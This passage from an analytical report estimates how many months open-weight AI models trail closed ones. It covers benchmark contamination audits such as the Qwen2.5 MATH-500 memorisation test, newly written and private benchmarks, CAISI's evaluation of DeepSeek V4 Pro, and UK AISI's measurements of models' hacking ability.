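Most of these errors make the private lag look longer, and the self-reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam probably make the public lag look shorter. The four-month difference between the two therefore probably overstates how much open-weight developers gain by targeting public questions. However, only a lot of error would eliminate the difference, and targeting remains a plausible cause of a good part of it.

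Private tests may still underestimate the lag in practical work. Developers can't train on hidden questions, but they can train on similar tasks, especially those with answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Ihle adds that large closed developers probably have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and focus less on benchmark scores. Ihle therefore guesses that open-weight models are more than 8 to 10 months behind on real work, but calls this speculation. The best evidence for it so far is Epoch AI's small trial with tasks from its own work.

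## Leaked test questions: who can check, and what newly written tests show

The longer lag on private benchmarks is only indirect evidence of leaked questions. A more direct check is to show a model part of a test question and see whether it can recite the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models that Alibaba released in September 2024. They found that one of these models had memorised a large part of MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

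The audit required access to the model weights, so outsiders could not repeat all of it on a closed model. Researchers therefore know much more about leaks in open-weight models than in closed ones, and that alone can make open-weight models look worse. Tests with new questions allow a more even comparison, although each type of new test has a weakness.

### The audit of Qwen2.5

An unexpected result from other researchers prompted the audit. They had trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning with random rewards, so that chance decided whether an answer counted as correct. The models' scores on MATH-500 still rose, while the same training did little or nothing for Meta's Llama. Qwen may have been so good at mathematics that even useless feedback helped, or its pre-training data may have included the problems and the extra training helped it retrieve the answers.

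Wu and colleagues gave models the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem's text and had them continue it, always taking the most probable next token. They counted how often the continuation matched the missing words exactly, and how often it contained the right final answer. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" from one problem, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and worked out the correct answer, 7, while Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

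For comparison, the researchers ran Llama on the same problems and both models on newer tests. These are the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem:

| Test | Newer than Qwen2.5? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the right answer | Llama 3.1 8B completes the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | No | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | No | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% |
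| AIME 2024 | No | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | No | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | Yes | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are the cleanest comparison because they come from the same American competition, a year apart, with 30 problems each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of six 2024 problems and no 2025 problems. It solved four of the 2024 problems when given the full text, and four when given only 40% of it. It solved five of the 2025 problems when given the full text, one when given 80% and none when given less.

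Minerva Math dates from 2022, but the model could reproduce almost none of it from memory. Models don't necessarily memorize public tests, so a benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to whether it has leaked.

Llama is a better control for completing questions than for answering them, because the version in the table wasn't trained as a chatbot and solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 in this set-up, even with the full text. Llama's chat version solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of those cut off after 60% of the text. A right answer to a partial question is therefore weaker evidence of a leak than an exact copy of the missing words.

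The audit also does not show how much the leak raised Qwen's score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of the full MATH-500 problems, and it might have solved many of the memorised ones even if it had never seen them before.

### Training on random rewards

Wu and colleagues then repeated the random-reward training on problems that could not have leaked. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's results. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

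The explanation depends on a limit in the training method, which restrains any token whose probability moves more than 20% from its starting value. With random rewards, the average effect is to push such a token back. If a token starts at a probability of 0.5, this effect pushes it down when it rises above 0.6 and up when it falls below 0.4. If a token starts at 0.85, the effect can only push it up, because the token would have to pass 1.02 to be pushed down, and no probability exceeds 1. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already nearly sure of, including memorised answers.

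This result supports the leak explanation, though less firmly than the completion test does. Much of the gain on MATH-500 came from Qwen adjusting to the format of the questions. Before any extra training, the model scored 50.6% with Alibaba's official chat format and 72.2% without it. Arithmetic is also a different kind of task from competition mathematics, so the experiments differ in more than whether the questions had leaked.

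### What outsiders can check

Anyone with the weights can repeat these experiments. With a closed model, an outsider can usually only send questions through the API and read the answers.

| Check | Open-weight model | Closed model through an API |
|---|---|---|
| How probable the model finds a test's exact wording | Yes | Rarely, because most APIs return little or no such data |
| Whether it completes a question cut off partway | Yes, including on the version from before chat training | Only on the chat version |
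| How it responds to further training | Yes | Only if the developer offers training, and then with limited control |
| The same model on questions written a year later | Yes, because the downloaded file never changes | Only if the developer still offers it unchanged |
| Old questions against new ones | Yes | Yes |

The version from before chat training, called the base model, matters a great deal for the completion test. Wu and colleagues ran the test on both versions of Qwen3-14B, a later Alibaba model, again showing 60% of each problem:

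| Test | Base model completes | Chat version completes |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 43.6% | 7.4% |
| AMC | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 0% |

A completion test on the chat version alone would have found no sign of a leak in AMC or AIME 2024. The chat version comes from the same pre-training as the base model, so the problems were in its training data too, but it had become much less likely to continue them word for word. Closed developers seldom offer their base models, so when a completion test on a closed model finds nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

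Even for open-weight models, these checks look only for traces of the training data. Searching the data itself would be more reliable, but developers seldom publish it, as Mozilla found. The Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 are a well-known exception.

Closed developers can search their own data and run every check in the table. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have done well because it had already encountered the flaws, so it built another version of the test from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra still did substantially better than Sol, so earlier exposure is unlikely to explain its whole lead. OpenAI kept the new version internal, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

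### Why more leaks turn up in open-weight models

Suppose that 30 out of 100 open-weight models and 30 out of 100 closed models have memorised part of a test. If researchers detect 80% of the open-weight cases and 20% of the closed ones, they will report 24 contaminated open-weight models and 6 closed ones. The open-weight models would look four times worse, even though both groups were equally contaminated. These detection rates are invented, but the real ones are surely unequal too.

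The Qwen audit shows that one family of open-weight models had a leak, but not that open-weight models have more leaks than closed ones. To test that, researchers need a method that works equally well on both, such as comparing scores on old and new questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Working at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, they commissioned GSM1k, a close imitation of the public school mathematics test GSM8K. People wrote its 1,205 new problems without help from language models.

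The newly written GSM1k problems closely resemble those in GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. GSM1k was therefore about as hard as GSM8K, or slightly easier, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain why a model would score much lower on it.

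Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's dropped at nearly every size, and so did some of the Llama models. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the wording of GSM8K tended to drop more, with a correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that they had memorised part of the test.

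In 2024, the clearest drops on GSM1k, a test that didn't depend on access to the weights, were in open-weight models. But the closed models were also the strongest, and Zhang and colleagues think that was the more likely reason for the difference. Mistral's largest model, which was closed, was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A strong enough model can solve school problems whether or not it has seen them, so a leak barely changes its score, and GSM1k can't show whether the closed developers had cleaner data.

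A model whose score drops on newly written problems may still be able to solve problems it hasn't seen. Phi-2's score fell 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size.

### Keeping a test clean

An imitation like GSM1k takes a lot of work to make and stays free of leaks only while its questions are unpublished. Zhang and colleagues discarded or filtered out more than 40% of the 2,108 problems they started with. They promised to publish the rest by June 2025, after which a developer's web data could include them. Even if the writers match the old test carefully, a small gap between the scores may come from differences in the questions rather than from a leak.

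A new test can be written from scratch instead of modelled on an old one. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts wrote programming tasks in codebases meant to be unfamiliar to the models. But the tasks build on open-source projects, so a model may have seen the surrounding code in training.

Rolling tests avoid ageing by continually adding questions. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests, MathArena uses recent mathematics competitions, and LiveBench replaces some of its questions at intervals. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that continually collects real software problems from GitHub. A question is clean for a given model if it appeared after the developer finished collecting that model's training data.

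The weakness of rolling tests is that the questions change along with the models. One batch may be harder than the next, so a lower score on new questions doesn't prove that the old ones leaked. The two AIME competitions show how large this problem can be. All three models below came out before AIME 2025, and each figure is Wu and colleagues' average over 16 attempts:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
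|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat version | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 5.4% | 0.4% |

The completion test suggests that a leak caused part of the fall in the first row. But Llama also lost nearly all of its much lower score, although its base model couldn't complete any of the 2024 problems from their first 60%. The score of Qwen's chat version hardly fell. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the 2025 problems may have suited these models less well. Without the completion test, the scores can't be used to separate the effects of memory from those of difficulty and luck.

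Measuring the lag with newly written questions requires running old closed models on them too, because the calculation compares today's open-weight model with closed models from months ago. If a developer has withdrawn one of those closed models, its scores come from an earlier batch of questions, which may have been easier or harder. Old open-weight models are still available to anyone who kept the files.

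Scores on rolling tests also depend on how each model is run. *SWE-rebench* gives every model the same simple harness, identical prompts and up to 128,000 tokens of context. It doesn't use function calling, a built-in format that some models use to operate tools. Using one harness prevents developers from gaining points with better software around the model, but the lack of function calling may hold back models trained to use it. This could make the measured lag longer or shorter, depending on whether open or closed models rely more on function calling.

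Private tests, such as CAISI's own software test PortBench, keep their questions hidden so that they don't need to be changed. But as with ARC-AGI, testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer, who could train on them. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed that developers typically don't train on such data, but held back a small number of finished problems in case they were wrong. If GSM1k leaked into training data, models would do worse on the held-back problems than on those the developers had received. Without such a reserve, a private test relies on developers not to train on its questions.

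### The IKEA furniture test

A newer test used photographs, which are harder to find on the web in advance than mathematics problems. At a staff outing, Epoch AI researchers laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked them in which step each part first appears. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 8 that the group later built a formal benchmark in which models have to spot assembly mistakes.

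The benchmark has 60 photos from three furniture builds. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and that open-weight models were about seven months behind. *How far behind are open models* gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, so seven months falls between the two ranges.

The top closed-model score rose 52 points in ten months, or 5.2 a month, so a small error in a score changes the estimated lag very little, even with only 60 photos. If the rise was steady, closed models scored about 44% seven months before they reached 80%. At that level, chance would typically move a score on 60 independent questions by about 6 points, which is a little over a month of progress. The real uncertainty is larger, because photos of the same build are not independent and closed models improved in jumps.

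The seven-month gap is reasonable evidence that the lag doesn't come only from private versions of familiar exams, but it is weaker evidence about leaks. Epoch AI thinks that AI models are generally worse at visual and spatial reasoning than at text-only reasoning, and open-weight developers may have put less work into it. There is also no older, public version of the test, so nobody can tell how much shorter the lag would have been if the photos had been on the web for years.

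### How a few points become months

The effect of a leak on the measured lag depends on how fast the frontier is rising. If leaked questions raise an open-weight model's score by some number of points, the lag shrinks by roughly:

months lost = 12 × extra points / frontier's gain in points per year

On Epoch AI's index, the same leak would cost more than twice as many months at the older rate of 6 points a year as at the reasoning models' 14 points a year:

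| Extra points from leaked questions | Months lost at 14 points a year | Months lost at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 8 |

The average score gap in the first months of 2026 was 8 points. If leaks had added 2 points to open-weight models' scores, the real gap would be 10 points. The lag would then be 8.6 months instead of 6.9 at the faster rate, and 20 months instead of 16 at the slower rate.

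A leak that adds two points to a model's index score is a large one. For a model with a middling score on a benchmark, two index points correspond to about 4 percentage points if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope and about 10 if it has ARC-AGI's. A leak in one of the 41 benchmarks would hardly change a model's index score, so to gain two points the developer would have to have trained on questions from many of them.

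The frontier rises in jumps, not smoothly as the formula assumes, so a small leak may leave the measured lag unchanged or shorten it by several months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, 5.1 months after the first closed model above that level came out. If 2 of those points had come from leaks (there is no evidence that they did), its real score would have been 149.6. GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes at 150, had passed that level in August 2025, so the lag would have been more than eight months. That increase of over three months is about twice what the formula gives for 2 points.

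Leaked questions also raise the scores of older closed models, which partly cancels this effect. If leaks add 4 points to the open-weight model's score and 3 to the closed models' scores, the measured lag shrinks as much as it would if the open-weight model alone had gained 1 point.

When an open-weight model matches an older closed model, its developer has had several more months to collect web data. If a test was published during those months, only the open-weight model could have trained on it. Public tests can therefore make the lag look too short even if open and closed developers filter their data equally well.

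### Training for the type of question

New questions don't remove the effect of benchmark targeting. GSM1k closely imitates GSM8K, so a developer who trains a model on a million similar school problems improves its score on both. The model might score no lower on GSM1k, even though its ability in school mathematics is a poor guide to how well it does anything else. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to a school that teaches its students to pass the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Those students would also do well on a new edition of the exam.

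In an invented example, an open-weight model scores 90% on an old test, 86% on new questions of the same type and 60% on unfamiliar work. A closed model scores 80%, 80% and 70%. The open-weight model's 4-point drop on the new questions could come from leaks, but that model still leads by 6 points there. The closed model leads only on the unfamiliar work. A researcher who compared the models only on the old and new questions would correct for the leak but still choose the weaker model for unfamiliar work.

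Developers can target tests more easily now that they can buy the training material. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes a market in environments, which are automatically graded practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and the companies following them, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for which someone can build a matching environment. Closed developers may be targeting the same tests, since they buy these environments first. The discount mainly explains how followers catch up on those tests with much less money.

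A test of an unfamiliar kind of task is the better check for targeting, but it costs more to make, and developers can train for it too once it becomes well known.

Lambert expects open-weight models to have more trouble keeping up as the frontier moves into accounting, law and healthcare. GitHub has plenty of public code to train on, but the data for specialised professional work is more often private. Little evidence yet shows how open-weight and closed models compare on such work, partly because it is hard to test.

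## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released its open-weight flagship, V4 Pro, in April 2026. According to its own results, the model was about as capable as closed models that were two months old. On May 1, CAISI, the US government's testing center, published an evaluation that placed the model about eight months behind the closed frontier.

The figures differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. V4 Pro did about as well as recent closed models on mathematics and science questions, but much worse on hacking, abstract puzzles and an unpublished programming test. Eight months is the better estimate of its lag in general ability, though it is an average and the lag varied widely between fields.

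### The scores

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month as V4 Pro.

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
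| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro was 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and no more than 7 points behind on any other test.

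CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into deliberately vulnerable software and find a hidden piece of text. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. The model's score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

The near-tie in mathematics is weak evidence that the models are equally good at it. All three solved more than 90% of the problems in each set, which left little room for a stronger model to score higher. FrontierScience is more informative because no model in the table scored above 79%. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 on that test.

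### From answers to ratings

To combine the results, CAISI uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the students are AI models:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is a simpler form of the curve behind Epoch AI's index. CAISI rates individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and gives them all the same slope, so the questions differ only in difficulty. CAISI chose this form because it is simple and predicts results well, but it can't represent differences in how sharply questions separate strong models from weak ones.

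CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale like that of Arena's ratings. On that scale, a lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 3.

| Model | Rating | Odds compared with V4 Pro | Chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14 times | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times | 76% |
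| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | – | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 times | 43% |

V4 Pro's closest match in the table is GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that CAISI also used to compare prices.

A statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each hacking challenge can give a larger gap than the raw scores suggest, which is how GPT-5.5 can lead by 460 points. If all the challenges were equally difficult, scores of 71% and 32% would be only 286 points apart. But suppose that, out of every 100 challenges, 20 are so easy that both models solve them and 20 are so hard that both fail. GPT-5.5 then solves 51 of the remaining 60, and V4 Pro solves 12. Those scores, 85% and 20%, are more than 500 points apart.

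### How the fields are weighted

CAISI weights the five fields equally, and weights the benchmarks equally within each field. Otherwise the fit would depend heavily on the benchmarks with the most questions. For example, SWE-Bench Verified has 489 problems, while the three mathematics benchmarks have 143 in total.

When all models answer the same questions, a one-parameter model ranks them by their weighted scores. Simple averages of the published scores therefore give a good idea of where V4 Pro's deficit comes from:

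| Field | V4 Pro's average | GPT-5.5's average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 32 | 71 | 39 |
| Abstract reasoning | 46 | 79 | 33 |
| Software | 59 | 79.5 | 20.5 |
| Science | 82 | 87.5 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 96.3 | 98.3 | 2 |

The gaps happen to add up to 100, so each is also that field's percentage share of the total gap. Hacking and abstract reasoning account for 72% of the total gap, although each was measured by only one benchmark. The shares are approximate because the full fit also included older benchmarks.

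### Two months or eight

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It also fitted a straight line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

Random variation in the test results can't explain the difference between a lag of two months and one of eight. If GPT-5's rating was also about 800, the American frontier rose by about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6, or about 33 a month. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's rating equals less than a month of progress.

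CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA Diamond, so the disagreement doesn't seem to come from a false score either. DeepSeek's report also compared V4 Pro with closed models on other benchmarks, but not on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond, where CAISI found the largest deficits.

The shorter lag can be found even in CAISI's own scores, which the next table averages in several ways. A positive number means V4 Pro is behind.

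| How the scores are averaged | Points behind GPT-5.5 | Points behind Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five fields with equal weight, as CAISI does | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| The same, with V4 Pro's hacking score 10 points higher | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| The same, without PortBench | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| The same, without abstract reasoning | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| Nine benchmarks with equal weight | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Only the six benchmarks where V4 Pro did well | 4.0 | −0.7 |

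In the last row, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6, one of the two-month-old models that DeepSeek says it matched. In every other row it is clearly behind. The results support DeepSeek's claim only without all three weak tests; removing any one of them, or changing the weights, isn't enough.

V4 Pro's lag also varied by task. CAISI had published GPT-5's scores on four of the same benchmarks in December 2025, and V4 Pro beat all of them. For example, it scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 63% for GPT-5, and 97% on OTIS-AIME, compared with 92%. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two reports. But if V4 Pro was ahead of GPT-5 on these tests and level with it overall, it must have been behind GPT-5 on others, and its lag on those was longer than eight months.

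Benchmark targeting could explain part of this pattern, because PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are unpublished. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public software test and by 16 on the private one. But secrecy can't explain the whole pattern, because V4 Pro's largest gap with GPT-5.5 was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public. V4 Pro may be worse at hacking, or DeepSeek may have had little reason to train for a test that few people use to compare models.

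### Is the test fair?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also points out that the gap between the US and China widens in CAISI's chart but has stayed fairly constant on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

The government has an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But American politicians can also have reasons to prefer a small gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued in a November joint report with the House's China committee that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The report cited NIST, CAISI's parent agency, on the hacking ability of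 a newer Chinese model. So the government's interest doesn't by itself show which way CAISI's results would be biased.

The Artificial Analysis index isn't a neutral check either. Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up on any of its tests for which they can buy practice tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides a better check. It compared a later open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with closed models on narrow hacking tasks and found that it performed like Opus 4.6, the same model that CAISI had found comparable to DeepSeek V4 Pro at hacking.

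CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, which is its main defence against the charge that it picked tests to suit a conclusion. The commitment prevents it from dropping benchmarks on which V4 Pro did well. But CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models were weakest at software and hacking, so choosing the suite in advance doesn't make the choice neutral. CAISI's chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's is more selective than the rating, because the CAISI half shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, while the eight-month figure uses the whole suite.

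Outsiders can't inspect PortBench's tasks, so they have to take CAISI's word that the tasks are sound and the scoring is fair. For the hacking score, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only a subset of the challenges and used the IRT model to estimate its score on the whole set. This corrects for a subset that is unusually easy or hard, but it relies on the assumption that a model's chance of solving a challenge depends only on a single ability and the challenge's difficulty. As the table above shows, neither a 10-point error in the hacking score nor the removal of PortBench would bring V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6.

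#### The harness and the token budget

For tasks with many steps, CAISI used the same simple harness for every model and limited how much text each could read and write. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. According to CAISI, the weighted total is:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new ones. The harness resends the growing conversation at every step, so the model's total input reaches 20 million tokens. The weighted total is 300,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 792,000, which leaves about a fifth of the larger budget unused.

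An equal budget makes the scores comparable, but it puts a model at a disadvantage if it needs more text to finish the same task, even if that text is cheap. A model might also do better in its own developer's harness. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and budget. These choices affect closed models too, and nobody has measured whether they lower V4 Pro's scores more.

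CAISI tried to run V4 Pro properly, using servers it controlled and DeepSeek's recommended settings, including maximum reasoning. It also reproduced the GPQA score, which is good evidence against the kind of hosting fault that worried Ihle. But GPQA is multiple-choice, so matching that score doesn't show that the model was working at its best over hundreds of steps with tools.

Small details of the setup can affect scores. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. Correcting an error of that size in one field would not close V4 Pro's overall gap, but a poorly suited harness could have lowered its scores in both hacking and software.

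#### The choice of weights

The right weights depend on the reader's purpose. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles matter little to a company that wants a model to answer science questions, and the hacking score alone is more useful to someone preparing for cyberattacks. Giving all nine benchmarks equal weight would cut the average gap to GPT-5.5 from 20 points to 14.4, because mathematics would make up a third of the total instead of a fifth. That would reward V4 Pro for doing well on tests that are nearly too easy to separate the models. CAISI's weights have a different weakness, because they count ARC-AGI-2 as much as all three mathematics tests together.

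### CAISI's other evaluations

CAISI had tested Chinese open-weight models twice before V4 Pro, but had not given a lag in months. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including some for security and censorship. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models.

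Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, whose results were uneven in the same way V4 Pro's would be. It scored 93.1% on the SMT mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but on SWE-Bench Verified and two hacking benchmarks it trailed both GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released more than five months earlier.

CAISI's next general evaluation after V4 Pro covered GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In hacking alone, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about four months.

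| Model | When CAISI published | Closest closed model overall | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | September 2025 | Not given | Not given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not given | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

CAISI had changed the tests, so the fall from eight months to six may not reflect rapid progress. The 15 benchmarks listed for the July result don't include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, or any other test of abstract reasoning. They include a new hacking benchmark, ExploitBench.

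On the eight benchmarks with scores for both models, GLM-5.2 was hardly better than V4 Pro. It scored 7 points higher on the hacking challenges, and the two were within about 2 points of each other on everything else. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro 43.8%, well within the margin of error. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model four months newer than the one it matched to V4 Pro. Some of the apparent catching up therefore probably comes from dropping the abstract puzzles from the evaluation.

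The July report also compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. Including Mythos Preview widens the score gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model but doesn't change the six-month lag, which depends on when American models reached GLM-5.2's level. The closed models were tested with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability.

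CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, so its figures aren't exactly open-weight lags. In 2025, the American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by May 2026, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. If Kimi K2.6 would also have beaten V4 Pro on CAISI's suite, the open-weight lag was shorter than eight months. The distinction between Chinese and open-weight models matters less for the July result, because CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model from any country when it came out.

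CAISI's later tests of open-weight models have been narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, as does CAISI's September assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues discuss CAISI's GLM-5.3 assessment alongside their own tests.

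## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag behind in hacking alone, whereas CAISI's overall ratings average several fields. AISI put the lag at four to seven months. The low figure comes from short, separate tasks and the high one from a simulated attack on a company network.

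### Two kinds of test

Each short task tests a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would typically need:

| Level | Security experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little, but a technical background | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
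| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score is the average success rate. AISI has 96 such tasks but used the 70 that allow comparisons with older models.

The token limit could have affected the result. In a Lyptus Research test described by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. AISI therefore repeated its comparison on all 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

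The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averages the number of steps it completes. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

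AISI tested two open-weight models that were candidates for the best at hacking when they came out:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step exercise | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step exercise | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

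GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, though the expert level has only eight tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points.

The range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the long exercise, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the closed frontier for hacking even when it was new. The five-month estimate for short tasks may also be too low. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Measured from GPT-5, the weaker of the two, the lag would be about eight months.

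AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new lags of 4 and 5 months on the short tasks are below that range, but GLM-5.2's lag on the long exercise is within it. The evidence that open-weight models have been catching up at hacking therefore comes mainly from the short tasks.

### Why the lag is longer on the long exercise

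A long chain of steps magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 97%, and a single failure ends the run. On a three-step task they succeed 94% and 91% of the time, a difference that could easily go undetected in a set of 70 tasks. On a 32-step task they succeed 52% and 38% of the time.

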